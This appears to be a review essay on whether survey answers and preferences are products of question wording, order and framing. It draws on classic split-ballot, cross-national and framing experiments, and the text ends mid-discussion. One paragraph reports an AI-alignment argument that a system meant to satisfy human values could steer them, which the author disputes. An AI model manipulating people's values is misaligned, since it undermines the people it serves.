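# Whether the values people report are products of how the question is worded, ordered and framed

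## What it would mean for a reported value to come from the question

Researchers find out what people value mainly by asking them. Pollsters ask whether a policy is right, economists ask what a wetland is worth, and AI companies ask raters which of two replies is better. An *elicited value* is what a person reports valuing, or is inferred to value, when asked to answer a question or to rate, price or choose something. Elicited values can shift when only the wording of the question, the order of the questions or the description of the options changes. Survey researchers have known this since the 1940s, but they still disagree with one another, and with psychologists and economists, about how much of an elicited value comes from the person and how much from the question.

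The standard example is a 1948 American experiment with two questions. One was whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send their papers the news as they saw it. The other was whether "a Communist country like Russia" should let American reporters do the same (as worded in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, 2014). When the question about Communist reporters came first, 37 percent of respondents said yes to it, compared with 73 percent when it came second. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the result in 1950. Stark, Silber and colleagues describe it in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018) as background to their own order experiments in twelve countries.

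The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. A person who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it hard to refuse Russian reporters the same access. Stark and colleagues name three conditions for an effect of this kind: respondents must accept the norm, favour one party over the other, and not think of the norm until the second question reminds them of it. Americans in 1948 easily met the second condition, because they favoured their own country and were hostile to Communist ones.

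The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Based on the counts Smith gives in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, about 57 percent favoured admitting Communist reporters when that question came first, and about 76 percent when it came second. (Smith's column headings reverse the two groups, but that contradicts his text, so these figures follow the text.) The groups had 174 and 170 people, which gives the 19-point gap a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the effect was real and probably smaller than in 1948.

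Almost all of the shrinkage came from people who heard the question about Communist reporters first. Their share of yes answers rose from 37 to 57 percent, while the share in the other order hardly changed. Better-educated respondents may think of fairness at the first question without being prompted. Americans had more schooling by 1980, though Stark and colleagues note a dispute over whether their cognitive skills had also risen. Milder feelings towards Communist countries would produce the same pattern. On either explanation, the size of an order effect depends on what respondents already think and feel, so a percentage from 1948 is weak evidence of how much order would affect answers today.

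### Split ballots and the kinds of effect

Both runs were *split-ballot experiments*. The researcher writes two or more versions of a questionnaire, randomly assigns one to each respondent, and compares the answers. Random assignment should give the groups much the same mix of people, so a gap too large for sampling error must come from differences between the versions. The researcher doesn't need to know the true answer to detect this gap. But each respondent answers only one version, so the researcher never sees how the same person would have answered another.

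The effect is named after what differs between the versions. A *wording effect* is a change in answers caused by phrasing a question differently. In the survey experiment *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, for instance, the mean score for legalising assisted dying in chronic disease was 3.67 when the wording focused on context and 2.84 when it focused on the concept. One source of wording effects is *acquiescence*, the tendency to answer yes or agree whatever the question.

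An *order effect* is a change in answers to a question caused by what the respondent heard before it. In the reporters example, the second answer moves towards the first. Order can also push answers apart, as in the assisted-dying experiment, where scores on the less controversial cases rose when the most controversial ones came first. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, call the first effect carryover and the second backfire.

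*Equivalence framing* describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways, as when a surgeon says either that 90 patients in 100 survive an operation or that 10 die. *Emphasis framing* draws attention to different considerations on the same issue, as when a question about permitting a march opens with either free speech or public safety. A respondent whose answer changes between the two march questions can at least point to a reason that only one version mentioned. Such a reason is much harder to find in the surgeon's two statements.

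*Sequential commitment* means getting someone to agree to small or easy things first to make a later agreement more likely. A canvasser who wants to put a large sign on someone's lawn might first ask them to put a small sticker in their window. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Sequential commitment resembles an order effect, except that the earlier step is an agreement and the questioner usually wants a particular answer at the end.

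### How many people a difference affects

It is tempting to read the 36-point gap of 1948 as 36 percent of people. That is only the smallest number that fits.

Let p be the share who say yes to one version and q the share who say yes to the other, and suppose that everyone has an answer they would give to each. Write c for the share who would say yes to both. Then p − c would say yes only to the first version and q − c only to the second, so the share whose answer depends on the version is p + q − 2c. The experiment does not reveal c. It cannot exceed the smaller of p and q, and it cannot fall below p + q − 1, or below zero, because the people who say yes at least once cannot make up more than the whole sample. Putting in those two extremes gives the range:

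|p − q| ≤ share whose answer depends on the version ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

For 37 and 73 percent the range runs from 36 to 90 percent. These are the two populations at its ends, and both produce exactly the published figures:

| Answer on admitting Communist reporters | Fewest people affected | Most people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in either order | 37% | 10% |
| No in either order | 27% | 0% |
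| Yes only when the question comes second | 36% | 63% |
| Yes only when the question comes first | 0% | 27% |
| Answer depends on order | 36% | 90% |

A *consistent respondent* is someone who would give the same answer under every version being compared. Leaving sampling error aside, between 10 and 64 percent of the 1948 sample were consistent. In 1980, between about one third and 81 percent would have given the same answer regardless of question order.

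The lower figure is exact if nobody moves against the main direction, which is roughly believable for the reporter questions. The obvious way to move against it is to say that Russia should not admit American reporters and then, to be fair, refuse Russian reporters too. By Smith's counts, only about 17 percent of those who heard the American question first in 1980 refused the American reporters. A wish to be fair therefore cannot by itself produce anything close to the 90 percent case, though careless answering could add to the number who move against the main direction.

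On other topics, question order may shift people's answers in opposite directions. Smith examined a survey that measured confidence in major companies before or after six gloomy statements, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Overall, the statements lowered confidence. But among people who agreed with none of them, 51.5 percent expressed a great deal of confidence after hearing them, compared with 40 percent before. Smith concludes that the total movement across individuals exceeds the net effect. The groups were small (68 and 40 people), and chance alone could produce a reversal of that size, so this is only a reason for caution about the lower bound.

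The same arithmetic applies when a split ballot finds no difference between versions. If half of each group says yes, the share of people whose answer depends on the version could be anything from zero to everyone. *Question order effects*, an experiment in a German online panel on solidarity with Germany and with Europe, found that order was only a minor threat to the answers. This is reassuring about the average, but it doesn't show how many individuals would have answered differently if the order had changed.

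### Three accounts of the difference

If the gap is real, one explanation is *distorted report*, in which the respondent already has a view but the question keeps them from reporting it accurately. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called the assumption behind this a philosophy of "articulated values", on which people know what they want on most matters an investigator might raise. The investigator's job is then to ask clearly and keep bias out. Contingent valuation, the practice of asking people in a survey what they would pay for cleaner water or a protected forest, relies on something like this assumption. One complaint against it, which Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic list in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, is that cognitive and contextual biases influence the results.

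If the distorted-report account is right, better measurement should shrink the gap. Privacy, time to think and clear terms should make different methods converge on one answer, and a person whose answer was distorted by one question should move back towards their real view when asked again under neutral conditions. Anyone who holds this account still has to decide which figure to correct, though. Embarrassment at looking unfair may have raised the 73 percent, or a reflex against the word "Communist" may have lowered the 37.

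On the opposite view, preferences are *constructed*, meaning that people form them while answering instead of retrieving them from memory. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, bases this idea partly on experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings of the same options. Such results violate procedure invariance, the principle that a person's ranking of options should not depend on how it is elicited. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if they do depend on the method.

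Fischhoff's philosophy of "basic values" offers a moderate answer, in which people hold a few general values and have to work out on the spot what these imply for an unfamiliar question. If values are constructed in this way, careful methods should keep producing systematically different answers. The effects should be large for unfamiliar questions and small for choices people have made many times, though an answer may persist once formed.

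In Tourangeau and Rasinski's model, a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and then fits that judgment to the available answers, perhaps editing it to seem consistent or respectable. The respondent retrieves only a sample of what is in memory, and the sample over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. An earlier question can make some beliefs come to mind more easily than others. Answers can therefore change even when the beliefs in memory are stable, so whether the value existed before the question depends on how "value" is defined.

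A third possibility is *unsettled considerations*. The person holds several relevant values, but these do not settle the matter. An American in 1948 could care about a free press and fair dealing, and also about keeping out agents of a hostile power, without ever having ranked these concerns. Each question order makes one of them more prominent. On this account, unlike construction, the considerations are the person's own and should stay the same, while the weight on each one changes. It predicts that answers will hardly change among people with commitments on only one side, that they will change most among conflicted people, and that no improvement in the questionnaire will uncover a single right answer for the conflicted.

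*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) has some evidence of this pattern. The method separately estimates a respondent's ideal answer to each of two questions and the importance they give each question. Putting question 1 first lowered stated answers to question 2 by about half a scale point and raised the importance share of question 1 by about 0.08, while the ideal answers moved only weakly. I would treat this as a hint, because the half-point shift is significant only at the 10 percent level and separating importance from ideal answers depends on the model.

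In Smith's data, the gloomy statements had their largest effect on people who agreed with exactly three of the six: 33 percent of them expressed great confidence in major companies before the statements and 10 percent after. Smith suspected that many people in this middle group had no real attitude and were answering more or less at random. His checks gave this little support, since less educated people and people who answered "don't know" elsewhere were no more common in the group. Its members may have had mixed feelings rather than no real attitude, but a middling score is consistent with either.

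Some writers on AI alignment draw a bolder conclusion, that many human values are underdefined, changeable and manipulable. On this view, most respondents held both press freedom and national loyalty only loosely, and there is no fact about which of their two answers was the real one. If accidental circumstances determine what people come to value, whoever controls those circumstances can steer people's values, and an AI system meant to satisfy human values could alter them.

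Two percentages are weak support for that conclusion. The bounds allow for a majority of respondents with firm views, and the same data could also arise if the question distorted how people reported their values. A change in someone's answer that lasts only for the interview also falls short of a change in their values. Some cases fall in between. Tourangeau and Rasinski hold that an earlier question sometimes produces lasting change, as when it leads someone to apply a norm whose relevance they had not seen. It is not obvious that this is manipulation, since pointing out to someone that fairness bears on the case looks more like an argument. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, reserves the label "propaganda effect" for earlier questions that supply new information or connections, such as asking people whether they knew how many Americans drunk drivers kill each year and then whether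 they favour tougher penalties. Even then, the information might be true and relevant.

### When the same words ask something else

The two groups sometimes answer different questions, although all three accounts assume they answer the same one. Smith gives the example of "what kind of car do you own?" People report their cars accurately in either case, but they give more model names when the question follows others about the brand of their washing machine, television and refrigerator, and more answers like "van", "sedan" or "convertible" when it is asked on its own.

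A pair of questions about abortion shows how hard it can be to tell why question order changes answers. When Schuman and Presser asked first about a married woman who wants no more children, 61 percent of respondents supported legal abortion for her. When that question followed one about a serious defect in the baby, 48 percent did. They suggested subtraction, in which respondents who have just considered birth defects exclude them from the reasons the married woman might have. But Smith points out that support fell by about 13 points both among people who accepted abortion for birth defects and among people who rejected it, and the second group had no good reason to subtract. He suggests redefinition instead, in which the question, when asked second, seems to exclude every special circumstance and to be about a woman who simply does not want another child. Another possible explanation is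 contrast, in which the question's meaning stays the same but her reason looks weaker beside a more serious one. Only about fifty people in each order rejected abortion for birth defects, so Smith's comparison is suggestive at best.

If two versions of a question get different answers because one is a bad measurement, there is a right figure and a researcher can try to recover it. If the versions ask different things, both figures may be accurate, and the same person can give both answers without contradiction. In that case, the average of the two figures doesn't measure opinion on either question.

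Clarifying the question is one way to test whether a reported value came from it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. Support was 12.5 percent after neutral questions and 27.5 percent after a block of questions on inflation, apparently because people took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was.

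The same approach could be applied to the reporters experiment. After a question about American reporters in Russia, a respondent may take the next question, about Communist reporters in America, as proposing an exchange. Someone can consistently support an exchange and oppose one-sided admission. A researcher could state both conditions by asking whether to admit Communist reporters if Russia admits American ones, and whether to admit them even if Russia refuses. If question order then stopped affecting the answers, most of the 36-point difference would have come from how respondents understood the question, and their views in 1948 would have been much more consistent than they appeared.

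## Experiments in national surveys

If an order effect depends on what respondents already think, it should appear in some countries and not in others. Stark and colleagues tested this between 2013 and 2015 by repeating two American experiments in random samples from twelve countries, with 25,640 respondents in all. One experiment was about money in politics and the other about abortion.

### Two order experiments in twelve countries

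In a 1947 poll, Gallup asked Americans whether labour unions should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates, and whether businesses should. Unions were more popular. Support for business spending was about 10 points higher when the business question came second, and support for union spending was about 7 points lower when the union question came second. The usual explanation is the norm of evenhandedness, as in the Communist-reporters experiment.

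Such a norm can only change answers if people favour one side to begin with. To check this, Stark and colleagues compared people who heard the union question first with people who heard the business question first. Of the eleven samples that got these questions, four favoured unions, three favoured businesses, and four had no significant favourite. These are the percentages saying yes in the 1947 poll and in the seven new samples with a favourite:

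| Sample | Businesses, asked first | Businesses, asked second | Unions, asked first | Unions, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | 13.3 | 23.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| United States, 2014 | 37.0 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 37.8 |
| Canada | 17.5 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 18.7 |
| Netherlands | 9.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| United Kingdom | 19.8 | 25.0 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| Denmark | 46.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 | 38.2 |
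| Taiwan | 20.7 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Iceland | 8.6 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

In six of the seven samples with a favourite, the less popular side gained support when its question came second. The exception was Iceland, where people preferred business spending and it still gained from coming second. In the four samples without a favourite (two from Germany, one each from Norway and Sweden), order made no significant difference. So the theory predicted where the effect would appear and, except in Iceland, its direction, which is harder than explaining one result afterwards.

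Support for the more popular side fell significantly only in the United States and Canada. Fairness would require a person who has just refused permission to businesses to refuse it to unions too, but in the other countries this norm seems to have led people to extend permission and rarely to withdraw it.

This comparison has a statistical weakness because it uses the figure for businesses asked first twice, to help decide whether unions count as the favourite and as the baseline for measuring how much businesses gain. If that figure is too low by chance, it will seem both that unions are the favourite and that businesses gain. This is unlikely to have happened in all six samples, but it may have made the theory look a little better than it is.

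The results also weaken the explanation that the reporters effect shrank after 1948 because better-educated people think of fairness without a prompt. Stark and colleagues ran 44 tests of whether education changed the effect of order on the spending questions, and two were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Narayan and Krosnick had found stronger evenhandedness effects among less educated people, and the disagreement has not been resolved.

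In the abortion experiment, support for abortion when a married woman wants no more children falls if the question follows one about a serious defect in the baby. Subtraction and contrast both require that people consider the birth defect a better reason for abortion. People did in eleven of the fourteen samples, and support fell in ten of those eleven. It fell by 10 points in one American sample, by an only marginally significant 5.5 points in the other, and by about 21 points in both German samples. Japan was the exception, perhaps because interviewers there asked the questions face to face, or because the translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of whether the woman should be able to get a legal one.

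The results from Denmark, Norway and Sweden don't fit either explanation well. Respondents there supported abortion about equally for either reason when they heard it first, yet support for the married woman still fell by 10, 11 and 3 points when they were asked about her second. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question may be too coarse, since a person can accept both reasons and still find one weaker. That is possible, but the same argument could be used to defend the theory against any sample where its condition seems to fail, so researchers would have to test it with a rating scale.

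The subtraction explanation has further problems. Subtraction takes some mental effort, so it should be stronger among educated respondents, but the pooled data lean slightly the other way. Also, when Bishop and colleagues asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects.

Order changed the level of support much more than it changed how countries compare. Across the four questions, the correlation between countries' percentages in the two orders ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. A researcher can use either order to find out whether Swedes are more permissive than Americans, even if neither gives the correct percentage for Sweden.

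### Changing a word or adding a reason

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which some Americans were asked whether the government should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should "forbid" them. Logically, answering "no" to the "forbid" question should be as common as answering "yes" to the "allow" question. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that it was 21 percentage points more common.

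Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent (his article is quoted in *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure). If so, the word reminds people of something they care about. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* offers a different explanation, based on later experiments, in which respondents have similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into a yes or a no. Someone who mildly dislikes such speeches might say no to "forbid" because a ban goes too far, and no to "allow" because a yes sounds like approval. If this explanation is right, we can learn about the verbs from the 21-point difference, but very little about how much Americans valued free speech.

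Rugg's result has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) tested it along with twelve other effects and found the asymmetry in all 36 samples, across ten countries and seven languages. Other forbid/allow questions are less predictable. Kamoen and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Holleman in which the effect was large on average but varied so much between experiments that some new ones would be expected to show the opposite effect. The two findings are compatible because Holleman's average covers many different questions and Klein's teams all repeated the same one.

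Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, tested the effect of naming a value in the question. One version asked whether someone who is against all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak", and the other whether they should be "allowed the freedom to speak". In 1974, adding "the freedom" had raised Americans' support from 65.8 to 71.7 percent. Forty years later, the increase was 2.8 points in two American samples combined. The increase was also significant in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but not in France, the United Kingdom or the four Nordic countries in the study.

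Silber and colleagues suggest that the word persuades only people who prize freedom. Survey measures of how much people value freedom predicted the size of the effect, but these were available for only eight countries, including just two of the five where the effect appeared. For all eleven countries, the researchers used mentions of freedom in the national anthem, which also predicted the effect. This measure is crude, however, and puts France among the countries that care less about freedom, even though its national motto begins with "liberty". Support was also already between 79 and 94 percent without the word, which left little room for an increase.

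In a well-known example from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey in the United States, some respondents are asked whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others are asked about "assistance to the poor". Far more people say "too little" about assistance to the poor. The word "welfare" may trigger a dislike that distorts people's real view of helping the poor. Or people may take "welfare" to mean particular government programmes and "assistance" to mean help of any kind, in which case they can want more help and less welfare without contradicting themselves.

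The polling company YouGov tested what happens when a question supplies a reason. It randomly assigned Britons one of three questions about the European Convention on Human Rights:

| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that the UK should leave, so that it can better control its borders | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Agree or disagree that the UK should remain, so that everyone has legal protection of their rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |
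| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |

YouGov describes the difference in responses to the two leading statements as a 37-point swing. That figure is the change in leave's margin over stay, and the share for leaving differs by only 17 points.

The last column helps show where these shifts came from. Compared with the neutral question, the argument for remaining added 13 points to the stay side and took almost nothing from the leave side, so on balance the gain came mainly from people who would otherwise have given neither answer. The argument for leaving added 18 points to the leave side, 11 from that group and 7 from the stay side.

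Some of the shift in the Convention experiment is probably acquiescence, because both leading versions asked for agreement and the neutral one didn't. In a separate YouGov experiment, 22 percent agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, and 24 percent did when the question said "agree or disagree". When the choices were "too much", "about the right amount" and "too little", 17 percent chose "too little". YouGov attributes the difference of 5 to 7 points to acquiescence, though the last version also offered a comfortable middle answer that the others lacked. If acquiescence had a similar effect in the Convention experiment, the supplied reasons would account for about 11 to 13 of the 18 points for leaving and 6 to 8 of the 13 for staying. The effect of acquiescence may well have been larger there, since YouGov regards opinion on the Convention as less settled.

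### When two wordings describe different policies

In March 2026 the American pollster G. Elliott Morris reported that 45 percent of adults favoured an "amnesty" for immigrants and 76 percent favoured a "path to citizenship". Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, calls this a 60-point swing "driven entirely by question wording". The 60 points are the change in net support, while the share in favour was 31 points higher with the second wording.

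But the two questions described different policies. The amnesty would give legal status to people who entered the country illegally, with no other condition. The path to citizenship would be open only to undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. A voter who wants to exclude recent arrivals and people with criminal records should oppose the first and support the second.

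Morris also reports that 51 percent of adults contradicted themselves on immigration. Some of his respondents answered two versions of the question, with unrelated questions in between. He could therefore count how many people answered the two versions differently, which an ordinary split ballot does not allow. But those people contradicted themselves only if both versions described the same policy. A pollster could separate the effect of the label from that of the terms by testing "amnesty" and "path to citizenship", each with and without the three conditions. Only a difference between labels under identical terms would be a wording effect in the strict sense.

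Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* reports that in 2019, 60 percent of Americans said plenty of "jobs" were available in their area, while 48 percent said plenty of "good jobs" were. Pew also asked about a hypothetical election with a million voters. If one of them was ineligible, 41 percent called it a major problem, compared with 69 percent if 10,000 were. The differences between versions in these cases suggest that respondents were paying attention.

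Many political wordings fall between these extremes. In another YouGov test, 53 percent supported removing "migrants arriving in the UK illegally on small boats" and blocking their return, and 48 percent supported the same treatment for "refugees" arriving from France by sea. YouGov says both wordings describe the government's policy, but a refugee has a claim to protection that a migrant need not have, so some respondents may have pictured different people. Support fell to 37 percent when a third version offered quick processing of asylum claims as an alternative. The drop need not mean that people changed their minds, because someone can support removal when it is the only proposal and prefer an alternative when one is offered.

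### How a question can change an answer

In Tourangeau and Rasinski's model, people interpret a question, retrieve relevant beliefs, form a judgment and report it. The model helps to sort these cases because the meaning of a difference in answers depends on the step at which it arises.

*Interpretation* follows the norms of conversation. Stark and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "How are you doing?" and gets an answer. That person wouldn't ask again straight away, so a listener who heard the question repeated would look for a new meaning. Survey respondents may likewise assume that a second, similar question is about something else. Subtraction in the abortion experiment would work this way.

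In the belief-sampling account of the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, retrieval is the main step in answering a survey question. Their 1992 article *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues. When asked a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, and recent events or earlier questions affect which ones do.

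A made-up example shows how a question can change people's answers without changing their beliefs. Suppose a person draws three considerations at random and goes with the majority. If half of their considerations about an issue favour yes, they say yes 50 percent of the time. If the question itself supplies one favourable consideration, they draw only two more and say no only if both are unfavourable. That happens a quarter of the time, so the chance of a yes rises to 75 percent. For a person with 19 in 20 considerations on the yes side, the same question raises the chance only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent.

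Under this model, the evenly divided person would give different answers on two occasions half the time, even if the wording stayed the same. A person can therefore be inconsistent without the question having caused it. The range for how many people are affected by question order assumes that everyone has a fixed answer to each version, so it no longer has a simple meaning.

Smith's data from a 1987 Chicago telephone survey bear on the retrieval account. Before a question on welfare spending, some people answered questions about the government's responsibility for the poor and others answered questions about economic individualism. Among those who agreed strongly with government responsibility, support for more welfare spending was 78.1 percent after the responsibility questions and 52.5 percent after the individualism questions. Among those who agreed less, it was 52.3 and 42.4 percent.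 The larger difference among those who agreed strongly is what one would expect if the earlier questions mainly reminded people of things they already believed.

Tourangeau and colleagues, who ran the survey, generally reported no such pattern in their own analysis. Smith's grouping also has a weakness, because half the respondents answered the responsibility questions after the welfare question, and their view on welfare may have influenced which group they fell into.

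Contrast effects occur at the *judgment* step, as when a block of metal seems light after a heavier one. Evenhandedness can also work at this step, if a respondent sees that a rule they accept applies to both sides. But it could equally work at the *reporting* step, where someone who still wants to refuse the other side says yes to avoid looking unfair, so Smith's classification lists this kind of effect under both steps. The percentages are the same whether respondents have reached a new view, at least for the moment, or are hiding their old one.

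Acquiescence usually arises in how people report their views, and the forbid/allow asymmetry does too if the "meanings of yes and no" account is right. Because a better answer format could remove these effects, they pose the least threat to the idea that people have stable values.

### How common the effects are

All the experiments so far come from researchers who had a reason to expect an effect. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*, did something different. They reported every one of the 110 experiments built into five telephone surveys with 4,414 respondents, run between 2012 and 2018. Most of these varied the order or wording simply as a precaution against bias, and together they allowed 144 tests. The last two columns give the number still significant after correction for running so many tests, first by the strict Bonferroni method and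 then by one that controls the share of false discoveries:

| What varied | Tests | Significant | After Bonferroni correction | After false-discovery correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answer options | 27 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Order of questions | 75 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Seemingly trivial wording | 27 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Substantive wording | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 144 | 31 (22%) | 10 (7%) | 13 (9%) |

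Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion on climate change is fairly robust and that policymakers can take it seriously. Telling respondents that temperatures had been rising "slowly" made no significant difference. Warning them that the proposed policies would raise the prices people pay also made no significant difference in any of nine experiments. Average effect sizes for the four kinds of change ranged from 0.06 to 0.10 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a V of 0.08 would be a difference of about 8 percentage points. The true averages are probably smaller, because chance variation produces a V above zero even when a change has no effect.

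Some of the 91 to 93 percent of changes that appear in the table to have had no effect may have had one too small for these surveys to detect. In a survey of 800 people split into two halves, with opinion evenly divided, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and nearly 13 under the Bonferroni correction for 144 tests. A real 5-point effect would usually go undetected. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant results in 144 tests at the 5 percent level, and there were 31, so some of the effects were real. Most were too small for these surveys to identify individually, and very few were anywhere near the size of the famous ones.

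The larger effects were also hard to predict. When a rating scale used "a lot" and "a moderate amount" instead of "quite a bit" and "some", the share of people who said that others were doing "a little" about global warming rose by 9 to 14 percentage points. Support for a cap-and-trade system fell from 62 to 49 percent when the question included a statement that economists expected it to cut emissions in the cheapest way, even though this sounds like an argument in favour.

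Answers about climate change may be unusually stable, because many Americans have heard about it for years and hold firm views. The changes to the questions were also mostly mild. In 2019 experiments discussed by Chen and colleagues, Motta and colleagues found clearer effects on answers about climate change when they used agree/disagree questions, offered a "don't know" option, or explained that greenhouse gases cause climate change.

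Older evidence covers more topics. Smith compared answers to 358 questions that appeared in different contexts on different ballots of the 1988 General Social Survey, and 3.6 percent varied significantly after he adjusted for the survey's design. In a 1971 Detroit survey, Schuman and Presser found significant differences on 8 of 113 attitude questions, two more than they expected by chance. Smith estimated one unplanned context effect in every 40 to 60 questions. He thought this was probably too low, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in fixed blocks, and effects are most likely between neighbouring questions on the same topic, as with the union and abortion questions.

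The famous experiments are a selected sample, because researchers write up and journals publish striking differences more readily than null results, and textbooks then choose the most striking of those. One sign of selection is that effects shrink when someone repeats the experiment. In the United States, the gain for business spending fell from 10.3 points to 6.1, the effect of "the freedom" from 5.9 to 2.8, and the abortion effect from 12.6 to 10.2 in one sample and 5.5 in the other. But selection may not be the only cause, because opinion also changed in the meantime. Support for business spending nearly tripled between 1947 and 2014.

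A single figure for the typical wording effect would not help much. Research on nudging, the attempt to change behaviour through small changes in how choices are presented, illustrates the problem. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) describes how one team corrected the published average for publication bias and got an effect of about zero. It argues that hundreds of studies with different methods, outcomes and populations cannot share one effect, so neither the original average nor the corrected one predicts what a particular nudge will do. The same applies to survey questions. The significant question-order effects that Chen and colleagues found averaged 6 points, but that average leaves out the smaller effects that did not reach significance.

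Even better estimates of the size of these effects would not show whose answers changed or for how long. A split ballot records each person's answer to a question only once, within minutes of the questions before it. Smith reviews experiments in which some order effects weakened little when unrelated questions separated the earlier question from the later one, but a meta-analysis by Tourangeau and colleagues found that such gaps do weaken order effects. Both findings cover only the length of an interview, so they cannot show whether an earlier question briefly affects what comes to mind or causes the lasting change that Tourangeau and Rasinski think possible.

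## Laboratory experiments on choices, prices and future lives

Pollsters often cannot tell whether two wordings ask about the same thing. Psychologists who study decisions tried to remove this doubt by stating outcomes in numbers, so that anyone could check that two versions describe the same options. In some of their experiments, people also made choices or set prices with real money at stake.

### The disease problem

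Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about lives lost:

| Version | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One chance in three that 600 are saved, otherwise nobody (28%) |
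| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | One chance in three that nobody dies, otherwise 600 do (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two sure options appear to be identical, as do the two gambles. This is equivalence framing. The share choosing the sure option differed by 50 points between the versions. By the bounds used for the reporters experiment, between 50 and 94 percent of people would have chosen differently in the other version. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, says that about 75 percent of participants showed the effect, but this doesn't follow, because nobody answered both versions.

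Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life or dollar matters a little less than the one before. In later work on gambles for money, they estimated that value grows roughly as the amount raised to the power 0.88. If the same held for lives, saving 200 people for certain would be worth 38 percent as much as saving 600, and a one-third chance of saving 600 would be worth 33 percent as much, so people would choose the sure option. In the version described in terms of deaths, 400 certain deaths would be 70 percent as bad as 600, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths would be 67 percent as bad, so people would choose the gamble.

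These margins are narrow. Tversky and Kahneman add that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes a sure gain look better and a sure loss look worse. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, isn't needed to explain the choices, because each group compares only gains or only losses.

The effect has replicated well, though at about half its original size. Researchers often express such results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. Kühberger puts the effect for problems like this one at about d = 0.60, roughly equivalent to 36 percent of one group and 64 percent of the other choosing the same option. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reported the same figure across 36 samples, after its teams replaced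 "the United States" with the local country and dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of nearly the same size.

An earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies using similar problems found that 63 percent chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a difference of 22 points. Experiments by DeKay and colleagues in 2022, which Kühberger also reviews, varied the numbers, the probabilities, the layout and what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), and found an average difference of 26 points. So the effect doesn't depend on the number 600 or on this particular story, but on average it is about half as large as the 50-point difference.

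### Whether both versions describe the same options

The main objection is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as a minimum. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that in ordinary speech a number often means "at least" that many. At least 200 saved is better than at least 400 dead, because the second means at most 200 survive. Someone who reads the options this way can choose the sure gain and reject the sure loss without being inconsistent.

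Mandel gave people a similar problem and, after they had chosen, asked how they had understood the number. With the usual wording, 64 percent said "at least", 30 percent "exactly" and 6 percent "at most". The frame affected choices only among people who had read the number as "at least". When the sure option also mentioned the other people ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), most respondents read the numbers as exact, and the frame did not affect their choices.

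This evidence has two weaknesses. The experiment had 147 participants, so at most about 44 people across both frames said "exactly", too few to rule out an effect of ordinary size. The question about meaning also came after the choice, so some people may have picked the reading that best justified their choice.

A more direct test is to put the word "exactly" in the options. Mandel did this in another experiment, and the difference between frames fell from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group instead of 38 and found a strong framing effect, which they reported in their blog post *Exactly* (2013). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the "exactly" wording in class for years. Among 250 of his students, 63 percent chose to save exactly 200 people and 25 percent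 chose to let exactly 400 die.

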